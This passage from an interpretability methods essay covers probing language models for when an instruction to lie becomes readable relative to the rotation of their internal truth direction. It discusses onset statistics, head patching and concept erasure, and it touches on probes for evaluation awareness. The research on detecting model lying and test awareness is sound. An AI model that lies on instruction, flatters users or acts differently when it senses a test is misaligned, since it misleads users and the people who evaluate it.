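At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity is negative, yet the real tags still have the shorter code. Voita and Titov found that code length was stable across ten probe settings, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the choice of probe.

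The two codes agreed in their experiments. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) prefers the online code, citing earlier work in which the variational code gave looser estimates. It also averages over ten random orders of the data, because the order affects the total code length. A study of lying should keep each topic's examples together when shuffling, so that each batch tests the probe on topics it has not seen.

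Code length does not show whether the model or the probe compared t and a. A small network can learn to compare two clean coordinates from fairly few examples, so the code for lying might be short even when the model encodes only t and a. Restricting the code to linear probes avoids this problem.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A final baseline applies the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights. This network has not learned what lying is, but its layers still carry information about the words of the prompt, so the baseline shows how well a probe can do with that information alone.

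A probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through one, and a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. The probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that it relied more on word identity when the network was untrained. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, random weights cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 89.56 to 38.84 per cent.

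Hewitt and Liang's baseline keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the processing of context, whereas Li and colleagues' baseline resets all the weights. For lying, the first is the stricter comparison. Because trained word vectors can already place "lie" near "deceive", a probe may transfer to an unseen wording without help from the layers. If the discrimination curves of the trained and untrained networks rise together over the first few layers, that part of the rise shows only that the instruction's words have reached the token being probed.

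These checks all concern whether the distinction is readable, not whether the model uses it, and each answers a different worry:

| Worry | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe has memorised its training examples | Accuracy on whole topics held out of training |
| It recognises particular wordings | Unseen wordings and roles; random labels per wording |
| It is reading the change in how truth is encoded | Removal of the honest and lying truth directions before training |
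| It has compared truth and answer itself | A linear probe on all four combinations, alongside a small network |
| It is too weak to find information that is there | The best probe available |
| It succeeds only after a great deal of training data | Description length |
| It needs only the words of the prompt, not what the model has learned | An untrained network and a classifier on the words alone |

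## Comparing the timing of the two

Comparing a model's change curve and discrimination curve by eye is an unreliable way to tell which began first. A weak signal reaches any given accuracy at a later layer than a strong one, even if both began at the same layer, and noise can shift either curve's apparent start by several layers.

### How finely to record

Comparing the timing requires a reading at every layer. With readings eight layers apart, as in part of Jayabahu's study, onsets at layers 10 and 15 would both appear at layer 16. Separating two onsets within one layer also requires a reading of h′, the stream between attention and the MLP. The constructed example therefore needs 65 readings per token, one of the input embedding and two for each of the 32 layers.

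The researcher should also record what each attention step and each MLP adds to the residual stream. Because the stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, a probe can succeed on it at layer 15 even if layer 15 contributed nothing. If a probe succeeds on the output of layer 15's attention, that shows this step added the distinction.

Layer numbers also need care, because studies count layers differently. Yang and colleagues number the 32 layers of their main model from 0 to 31. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) recorded the residual stream before each layer's attention, so a reading at layer 9 shows the stream just after layer 8.

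### A lag between signals that start together

Suppose that two signals both start at layer 10. Each is a separation between two groups of activations, measured in standard deviations. One separation grows by 0.45 per layer and the other by 0.15. If the groups are equal in size and their scores follow normal distributions, the best cut-off is halfway between them, and the accuracy is

Φ(d/2)

Here d is the separation and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

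| Layer | Strong signal, separation | Strong signal, accuracy | Weak signal, separation | Weak signal, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 0.45 | 59% | 0.15 | 53% |
| 13 | 1.35 | 75% | 0.45 | 59% |
| 16 | 2.70 | 91% | 0.90 | 67% |
| 19 | 4.05 | 98% | 1.35 | 75% |
| 32 | 9.90 | 100% | 3.30 | 95% |

The strong signal reaches 75 per cent at layer 13 and the weak one at layer 19. If the strong signal is the change in how the network encodes truth and the weak one is the distinction, the change seems to come six layers earlier, although both began at the same layer. The artefact can also reverse the true order. If the distinction had started before the change, at layer 6, it would reach 75 per cent at layer 15, still two layers after the change.

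This false lag grows with the threshold. At 60 per cent the signals cross at layers 12 and 14, and at 90 per cent they cross at layers 16 and 28. A true delay between two signals that grow at the same rate would be the same at every threshold, so a lag that widens as the threshold rises may be false.

Very high thresholds are the most misleading. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add numbers, treats a probe accuracy at or near 100 per cent as the sign that a layer has formed a clear and stable representation. It then orders kinds of information by the layer where each reaches that accuracy. This finds the layer where information is fully readable, which can be many layers after it first appears. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the strong signal in the example would qualify at layer 21 and the weak one never would.

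Scaling each curve to its own peak does not fully remove the lag between the two signals. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) defines the onset layer as the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. Under this rule, the signals in the example start at layers 13 and 18, five layers apart. Accuracy flattens as it nears 100 per cent, which makes the strong signal seem to rise early. If the researcher instead plots separation and divides each curve by its maximum, the two curves coincide. The researcher should measure separation directly from the probe's scores on held-out data, because calculating it from accuracy would give an infinite value for a probe that gets every example right.

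The choice of threshold matters when a signal grows gradually, but in *The Shape of Wisdom* the curve jumps from a low plateau to a high one within a single layer, so any threshold between the plateaus is crossed at the same layer.

Sampling error makes the crossings even less certain. One held-out group of eight topics contains 160 activations, and at a true accuracy of 75 per cent the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 160), or about 3.4 points. The weak signal's accuracy rises by about 2.4 points per layer at that stage, so an error that large moves its crossing by more than a layer. If all the predictions within a topic were right or wrong together, the standard error would be about 15 points.

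Scanning many layers for the first significant result also produces false alarms. With 32 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no signal anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. In the example, layers 1 to 10 contain no signal, so the chance of finding a false onset there would be 40 per cent.

The true rate is lower because adjacent layers are highly similar, as *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) notes. But the similarity also makes a chance success at layer 6 likely to recur at layer 7. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks when categories of words become readable during training, counts an onset only if accuracy stays above a threshold for three successive checkpoints. The same rule gives weaker protection against chance successes across layers, because three neighbouring layers may provide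 little more evidence than one.

### Lessons from recordings of the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train a classifier on brain activity at each moment after a person sees or hears something, with time points in place of layers. They use electroencephalography (EEG) or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which record the brain's electrical or magnetic activity hundreds of times a second. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, used MEG data to show that how researchers prepare the data and train the classifier can significantly affect the results.

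The cluster-based permutation test is a popular way to handle so many tests. The researcher tests every time point, groups neighbouring points that pass a threshold, and adds up the test statistics in each group. They then shuffle the condition labels many times, repeating these steps and recording the largest total each time. A cluster in the original data counts as significant if its total exceeds most of the totals recorded from the shuffled data.

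A cluster-based permutation test gives one p-value for the whole cluster, not for its first point. In *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect*, Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) object that researchers still use the test to claim that an effect began at a certain moment. Likewise, a significant cluster across layers 13 to 32 would show that the conditions differ, but not that they first differ at layer 13.

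Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, measured how far such estimates miss. In the simulations, a signal began at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250. Each of 10,000 runs compared 50 trials of pure noise with 50 trials that also contained the signal. The table shows four of the six methods tested:

| Method | Typical delay | Average error | Onset placed too early |
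|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 ms | 24.8 ms | 5.6% |
| Cluster test | 34 ms | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| Threshold from the largest shuffled value | 44 ms | 45.8 ms | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate | 22 ms | 48.6 ms | 32.3% |

All the methods typically detected onsets late, because a signal is weakest when it begins. More data reduced the delay, but the cluster test was still 18 milliseconds late with 150 trials per condition. The method that controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among the positive results) had the smallest typical delay, but it placed nearly a third of its onsets too early. The tendency to be late should carry over to language models, but the sizes of these errors do not, because language models have a few dozen layers and a different kind of noise.

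Rousselet also argues that none of the standard significance tests estimates an onset, even if it gives a valid p-value at each point. An onset is a lasting absence of an effect followed by its lasting presence. A researcher who picks the first significant point treats a non-significant result as proof of absence and assumes, without testing, that the points on either side differ. Change-point detection avoids this by looking for where the series as a whole changes. But it finds an onset even when there is no effect, so Rousselet suggests first testing whether an effect exists.

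Comparing two onsets cancels out the delay only if both are delayed equally. Rousselet points out that the delays may differ if the two signals have different shapes or signal-to-noise ratios. The change curve and the discrimination curve will usually differ in both, so subtracting one late estimate from the other does not remove the false lag.

Other methods fit a smooth curve to the whole series. Nalborczyk and Bürkner, in *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, estimate the probability that the effect exceeds zero at each time point, accounting for neighbouring points and differences between participants. They report that this estimates onsets better than conventional methods do. *A novel method for detecting the onset of experimental effects* applies a related model to eye-tracking and allows direct comparison of onset times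 between conditions. A smooth curve suits gradual growth across layers, but it would blur a jump within one layer, like the one in *The Shape of Wisdom*, and could place the onset too early.

### Estimating the difference between two onsets

A procedure for the lying test can combine these lessons:

1. Establish that each signal exists. Shuffle the labels many times, record the largest value across all layers each time, and require the real curve to exceed 95 per cent of these.
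2. Express both curves as separations and subtract their baselines. For the change, the baseline is the difference between two honest instructions with different wordings. For the distinction, it is how well a probe separates arbitrary groups of wordings.
3. Divide each curve by its own ceiling, so that the shapes can be compared.
4. Fit a line that is flat up to an onset t and then rises, with a plateau if the curve has one. Every layer contributes to the estimate of t.
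5. Resample topics as for the accuracy intervals, refit both curves on each draw, and report an interval for the difference between the two onsets.

Brain researchers already do something like the last step. *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia* resampled participants 1,000 times and recalculated the onset and the peak each time to get a distribution of the differences between groups. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* used the same technique to put intervals around onsets and the differences between peaks. In the lying test, the researcher resamples topics instead of participants. If the researcher retrains the probes on each draw, all copies of a topic must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data.

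Without noise, the fitted line puts the onset of both signals in the example at layer 10. Noise makes the weak signal's onset harder to locate. With 80 held-out activations per condition, the standard error of a small separation is about 0.16. If layers share the same error, which is likely because they are similar, an error of that size moves the strong signal's estimated onset by about a third of a layer and the weak signal's by a whole layer. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would then extend roughly two layers either way, and further if results cluster by topic. If the interval includes zero, we can't tell which signal began first or whether they began together.

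The comparison is also biased towards finding the distinction first. A change in the encoding of truth cannot show up until truth is readable, whereas an instruction to lie can be readable much earlier. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truth becomes readable only in the middle layers for statements that include negations. If the distinction appears at layer 5, and truth becomes readable at layer 12 and already differs between the conditions there, the distinction came first only because there was no readable encoding of truth to change before layer 12. The researcher should therefore report the layer at which truth becomes readable under the honest instruction, alongside the two onsets.

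### Why the order at one token can mislead

The network can form the distinction at one token and use it at another. In this invented example, each number is an onset layer:

| Token | Distinction | Change in the encoding of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction to lie | 4 | no statement yet |
| "Japan" | 9 | 12 |
| Last token of the prompt | 20 | 14 |

By layer 4, the network encodes at the instruction's last token that it is to lie. Attention carries this information to "Japan" by layer 9, where it causes layer 12 to reverse the truth value. Attention in layer 14 then copies the reversed value to the prompt's last token. A probe at that token cannot detect whether the network is to lie until layer 20. A researcher who probed only there would wrongly conclude that this information came too late to have caused the reversal.

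If the distinction was readable in a layer below 14, at the same token or an earlier one, it could have guided a change at layer 14. To rule this out, the researcher has to probe the lower layers at all of those tokens. At the tokens of the instruction itself, the word "lie" alone can separate the prompts, so the result there depends on whether the probe has to work on wordings it was not trained on.

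Prompts differ in length, so the researcher should match tokens by their role, such as the end of the instruction, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The researcher should also choose these tokens in advance, because probing more tokens gives more chances of a false alarm, and the earliest onset found among many tokens tends to be too early.

### Rotation in models told to lie

Yang and colleagues come closest to carrying out this comparison. Their main results are from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they repeated the work on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In each of four tasks, they compared a control condition with an experimental one:

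- In the lying task, the model judged factual statements with an ordinary or honest prompt and with an instruction to answer falsely, which they worded in 156 ways.
- In the sycophancy task, an instruction told the model to agree with a user who had stated a wrong opinion.
- In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table. The model said whether an object was on the left or right from Alice's point of view, which the prompt stated, or from Bob's.
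- For hallucination, the negative control, they compared questions that the model got right at least eight times out of ten with questions that it got wrong at least eight times out of ten. No instruction told it to alter its answers.

For each layer and condition, they found the truth direction by taking the difference between the average activations on true and on false statements. They then computed the cosine between the control and experimental directions.

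In the earliest layers, activations from the honest and lying conditions largely overlapped. True and false statements then formed separate clusters, and the truth directions in the two conditions were roughly parallel. Over the following layers, the lying direction turned away from the honest one, passed through a right angle, and ended up nearly opposite. The pattern held across a wide range of wordings but was noisier in OLMo, which often failed to follow the instruction to lie. Truth was readable for several layers before the lying direction began to turn, so the turn's late start is unlikely to be due only to the lack of a measurable truth direction in the earliest layers.

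The onset was at about layer 9, where the cosine began to fall below 1. Yang and colleagues also followed single trials through the layers along their classifier's truth, instruction and success directions. The paths for an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed lie began close together and started to diverge at about layer 9.

This agreement does not show which comes first. The paths depend partly on the truth direction, so the rotation can itself make them diverge. Finding the layer where the distinction appears would require a separate onset for the instruction direction. Yang and colleagues give no rule or interval for either estimate of layer 9, and they report one reading per layer at a single token. The two changes could therefore occur at the same layer or a few layers apart, in either order.

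Failed lies, in which the network was told to lie but did not, followed the successful lies along the instruction direction. Along the truth direction, they matched neither the successful lies nor the honest answers. The network therefore encoded the instruction even when it did not lie, so this signal alone does not produce the full change seen in successful lies.

#### The rotation metric and the filtering

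To summarise each curve in one number, Yang and colleagues take the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half:

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the cosine at a layer in the first half and cⱼ is the cosine at a layer in the second half. An r of 2 means the directions went from identical to opposite. The metric does not show where a rotation begins, since one that begins at layer 3 and one that begins at layer 15 can have the same r.

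Taking the largest drop also rewards noise. Suppose that the cosine is really 0.5 at all 32 layers and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 16 early values will then exceed the lowest of 16 late ones by about 0.35 on average, although nothing has rotated. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the truth labels 10,000 times and recomputed the metric:

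| Task | Average r | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The result for lying is strong. For sycophancy, shuffled labels often gave a drop at least as large, so the metric provides no evidence of rotation there, although Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent in both tasks. The negative control has a smaller drop, but it is significant. Yang and colleagues say that cosine is less meaningful for hallucination because a single direction doesn't capture the representations well. A significant r therefore doesn't establish that a well-defined truth direction has rotated.

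Their main analyses also leave out trials on which the model did not follow the instruction. This ensures that the lying condition contains lies, but it also makes a direction that encodes only the coming answer appear to reverse, as may have happened in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. If so, layer 9 would be where the answer starts to outweigh the truth. Filtering can also leave different statements in the two conditions if some are harder for the model to lie about. Keeping only statements on which the model follows both instructions would prevent this.

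Without the filter, the average r for lying falls from 1.448 to 1.291. Among failed lies alone, it is 1.030. If the direction followed only the model's answer, failed lies should show almost no rotation, so this result suggests that the direction also depends on something else. But the failed-lie average covers only six wordings, compared with 150 for successful lies, and a direction estimated from few trials is noisier, which by itself raises r.

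#### Patching attention heads

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the parts of the network that cause lying are the same parts that cause rotation. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads*, which separately move information between tokens. The team ran the model on honest prompts, replaced a head's activation with its average from the lying runs, and measured how far this pushed the output from the correct answer towards the false one. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each.

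Most heads had little or no effect, but a handful, mainly in layers 13 to 15, had a large one. When the team patched the top-ranked heads together, adding one at a time up to 30, the first few produced most of the change in the answer. The truth direction also rotated further as they added heads. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the answer or the truth direction.

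Yang and colleagues conclude only that the rotation and the lying seem to have a common cause. The experiment does not show that rotation causes lying, because the patched heads could reverse the answer by one route and rotate the truth direction by another.

The use of averages makes the result more relevant to the lying test. If true and false statements are equally common, an average over lying runs contains almost no information about whether any particular statement is true, but it can contain whatever the lying runs share, such as the instruction. This shared information in a few heads was enough to change the model's answers and rotate the truth direction, which supports the view that some version of the distinction drives the change. The information could still be a general signal to give the opposite answer, which is more plausible because a similar rotation occurs in the spatial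 task, where no dishonesty is involved.

These heads are in layers 13 to 15, so they cannot affect layer 9 while the model processes the prompt, and they cannot have started a rotation that was already under way there. Either other components with weaker effects started it, or the small early drop in cosine is noise and the real rotation starts later. Estimating the onset with an interval and patching the heads below layer 10 as a group would help decide between these explanations.

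### The best layer and the first layer

Many probing studies report the layer where a probe does best. This *peak* differs from the onset. For example, a distinction can become readable at layer 5, improve slightly over the next 25 layers and peak at layer 30.

The position of the peak means even less when a probe is nearly perfect at many layers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) separated reasoning problems from factual questions in a 28-layer model. A direction computed from the difference between the two groups' averages worked best at layer 18, and one taken from a trained probe worked best at layer 12, but both had an AUROC of 1.00.

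Manek studied the peak for evaluation awareness in 11 models, using the method that Nguyen and colleagues had applied to Llama-3.3-70B. Depth in the table is the layer of the peak divided by the number of layers:

| Model | Depth of peak | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.330 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.960 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.970 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.560 | 0.690 |
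| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.430 | 0.694 |

The peak moves from late layers to early ones as Qwen and Gemma models get larger, except in the smallest Qwen model. The two Llama models don't show this shift, but they are close in size. Manek tentatively suggests that small models detect tests from local cues that become separable only after much processing, while larger models encode the distinction more abstractly and make it accessible earlier. Manek warns that a late peak may mean that the network computes the feature late, or that the feature is present earlier in a form a linear probe cannot read.

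The earliest peaks probably reflect differences in vocabulary between the test and deployment questions. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first reading, which consists of the input embeddings because Manek recorded the stream before attention. Manek built each direction from activations at the answer token, such as "A" or "B", and then scored prompts by averaging over all their tokens. At the first reading, the answer token's activation depends only on which token it is, so the direction cannot contain anything the model has worked out about the prompt. This direction still separated the two sets of questions with an AUROC of 0.754.

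*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found the peak at layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B, and at layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B. It suggests that prior exposure to evaluation data may contribute to these early peaks. Manek's checks for memorisation did not support that explanation for the benchmark used, though they could not rule out broader exposure to writing about AI evaluation. The agreement between the studies makes the early peak in Qwen-2.5-32B more credible as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the probe detects awareness of a test, especially since Devbunova found that such probes respond mostly to the format of a prompt.

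A layer number from one model is a poor guide to another. Dividing by the number of layers doesn't solve the problem, because peaks range from 2 to 97 per cent of the way through the network within the Qwen family alone. Onsets vary too. Across four models in *The Shape of Wisdom*, the answer to a question becomes readable between 47 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. So the onset at layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives little reason to expect one at layer 9, or at the same relative depth, in another model. Researchers have to plot both curves for each model, and can then compare models by which signal appears first.

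## Testing whether the model uses the distinction

Suppose a model's curves show the distinction at layer 9 and the change in the encoding of truth at layer 12. The layers in between had access to the distinction, but the change may have a different cause. A probe can read information that no later layer uses, even if the probe is linear and has high selectivity.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, partly because each step of the network receives its input through a matrix of weights, and any direction that the matrix maps to zero has no effect on the result. For example, if an MLP has 16,384 hidden units and writes to a residual stream of width 4,096, at least 12,288 independent directions in its hidden layer have no effect on the stream. A probe could still detect lying perfectly along any of them. Fewer directions in the residual stream itself have no effect at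 all, because several later layers take input from it. But a direction that affects one kind of output may still have no effect on the answer being studied.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks encode properties their task does not require. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained comparison networks on the same amount of ordinary data. In a recurrent network that averages over the words of a sentence, a probe identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

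Much of this information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the networks started with random vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, but it was again nearly the same with and without variation in tense. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings made of "a" and "b". They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance although it was pure noise. Smaller networks encoded the "c" less well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity. A large language model has plenty of spare capacity, and its activations could encode the difference between lying and honesty because this helps it predict dialogue in novels.

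A gap between what a probe can read and what the model does may suggest, but does not prove, that the model doesn't use the information. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows such a gap on a set of 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions. A linear probe at layer 15 separates the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 per cent, yet the model abstains on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions, slightly less often than on the answerable ones (27 per cent).

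These rates show that the model does not reliably use the information to abstain, but the information may still have some effect. It might make the model more likely to abstain while another feature of the questions, such as a speculative tone, makes it more likely to answer. It might also affect how the model words its answers. The probe might be detecting a difference in style rather than answerability, because the answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets and the dataset's creators wrote the unanswerable ones. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

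### Erasing a distinction

*Erasure* removes from activations the component that lets a linear probe read a label. To erase the difference between lying and honesty at one layer, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Using the training topics, average the activations under each instruction and take the difference, δ = μ(lie) − μ(honest). Divide δ by its length to get a direction u.
2. During a run, subtract the activation's component along u, measured from the overall average μ:

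   h′ = h − [u·(h − μ)] u

3. Train a new probe on the erased activations and test it on held-out topics. The failure of the old probe would prove little, since the information might remain along directions that it ignored.
4. Run the remaining layers on h′ and record how often the model lies.
5. Probe the later layers for the distinction and measure the change curve again.

One subtraction is enough for two conditions because of a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, on any of the usual training losses, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Step 2 makes the two averages equal on the training topics, but they are only approximately equal on new topics, so step 3 is still necessary.

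An older method, *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a linear probe, removes the direction of its weights, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until the probes fail. A probe gives less weight to noisy coordinates, so its weights usually do not point along δ. Each pass therefore leaves behind part of the difference between the averages.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

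h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where w = Σ⁻¹δ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how the coordinates vary together. LEACE thus measures how much to remove with the weights of the best linear probe, but subtracts it along the line that joins the two averages.

In a two-dimensional example, honest activations cluster around (−1, −1) and lying ones around (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second.

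| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy of a retrained probe | Average squared change to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Iterative projection, one pass | 1 | 62% | 2.3 |
| Iterative projection, two passes | 2 | 50% | 12.0 |
| Subtraction along u | 1 | 50% | 7.0 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 3.8 |

The second pass of iterative projection succeeds only by erasing the whole activation. In a real network it erases less, but still a lot. When *LEACE* compared the methods on parts of speech in BERT, the LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 passes of iterative projection removed 360 and probes could still beat the baseline.

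### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT relies on grammatical properties when it predicts words. They erased each property from the last layer by iterative projection and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without erasure was high because the input included the word it had to predict.

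| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, no erasure | Random directions erased | Property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Parts of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
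| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The two phrase boundaries are the best examples of information that is decodable but apparently unused at this layer. Probes detected them with more than 80 per cent accuracy, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

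As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the network and retrained its output step. If erasure had removed only the property, accuracy should have recovered. It recovered to 97.3 per cent for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for dependencies, where removing 738 directions had evidently destroyed other information too.

The size of these effects depended heavily on the method of erasure. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. Mean projection removes one direction per class, found from the class averages. The table gives accuracy at word prediction after erasing the property, with the result for random directions in brackets:

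| Method | Dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two tests provide no evidence that BERT uses the property. Tests with mean projection and LEACE do provide that evidence in all three cases. But the apparent damage from removing dependency information falls from 85 points with iterative projection to 7 with LEACE.

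Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at one layer and probed the layers above it, which is close to what the lying test requires. When the word was visible and coarse parts of speech were erased at any of the first seven layers, later layers largely recovered, and probes on them scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Erasure in the upper layers lowered scores by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, early erasure did more lasting damage, and after erasure at layer 2 the later probes scored only 33 to 42 per cent.

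A distinction erased at layer 9 could likewise return by layer 11, because attention can copy it from other tokens. *LEACE* introduces *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. The researcher fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the result and fits another eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on ordinary activations and then applying them together may fail, because each erasure changes what later layers produce. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

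Even the layer where erasure has the largest effect can depend on the method. For parts of speech in BERT, the effect was largest at layer 6 with iterative projection and at layer 11 with LEACE. A researcher who used only one method could easily mistake its peak layer for a fact about the network.

### Removing too much or too little

If the model stops lying after an erasure, the cause may be other information that the erasure removed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can give weight to features that merely correlate with its label, even when the label's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because training favours a wide margin between the classes, and a correlated feature can widen the margin for the hardest examples.

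Kumar and colleagues, who criticize amnesic probing in particular, give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. A gender probe has picked up some information about profession, so projecting out the probe's direction reverses the classifier's prediction for some people. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

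In the four-cell design, truth cancels out of the difference between the averages if half the statements under each instruction are true and the network encodes true and false symmetrically. But erasing that difference still removes anything that always accompanies the instruction to lie, including a general signal to give the opposite answer. To test for this, the researcher can apply the same erasure to Yang and colleagues' spatial task. If the model can no longer reverse left and right there, the erased direction was not specific to lying.

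Erasure can also leave the distinction readable within groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied numerical summaries of chest X-rays that hospitals might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The researchers used LEACE to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. Across all patients, an attacker using the erased data was worse at telling who had a tube than one who knew only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the data still revealed who had a tube.

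Lying is an extreme case of this problem. A coordinate that encodes only the answer the model is about to give averages zero under both instructions, so LEACE does not remove it. Yet when the statements are true, that coordinate identifies every lie. The researcher should therefore also probe for lying separately within the true statements and the false ones.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each group. In the lying test, this version is safe only at layers that do not yet encode the answer. Among true statements, the lies are exactly the "false" answers, so at later layers it would delete the answer. The model's behaviour would then change whether or not it had used the distinction.

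Finally, LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail, but the network's own MLPs are nonlinear. If a small neural network can still detect lying from the erased activations, later layers may be able to do so too. If it can't, later layers still might, since the small network may be too weak. *LEACE* conjectures that in general no edit can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying other information.

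### Testing both directions

If the distinction causes the change in how the model encodes truth, erasing the distinction should prevent the change. If the change produces a later distinction, undoing the change should remove that distinction. Either experiment can succeed without the other.

For the first, suppose again that the distinction begins at layer 9 and the change at layer 12. The researcher erases the distinction from every layer up to 11, at the instruction's tokens and all later ones, then measures the change curve from layer 12 onward. Erasing it only at the last token would not be enough, because attention in layer 12 can use information from every earlier position.

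The erasure must also be narrow. Removing every difference between the honest and lying activations would make the runs identical, so the change would disappear regardless of its cause. Averaging over many wordings of each instruction helps, because the difference between the averages is mainly what the lying instructions have in common, and erasing it leaves what is specific to each wording. As a control, the researcher can sort the wordings into two arbitrary groups and erase the difference between their averages.

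To undo the change, the researcher runs each statement under both instructions. At every layer from 12 onward, the lying run receives the truth component from the honest run:

h′ = h(lie) + P Pᵀ [h(honest) − h(lie)]

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane containing the honest and lying truth directions. Multiplying an activation by Pᵀ gives its coordinates in that plane, and multiplying those coordinates by P turns them back into a vector. The researcher then tests the later layers for lying with a probe trained on activations whose component in that plane has been removed. An ordinary lie probe might lose accuracy merely because the patch had overwritten coordinates it uses.

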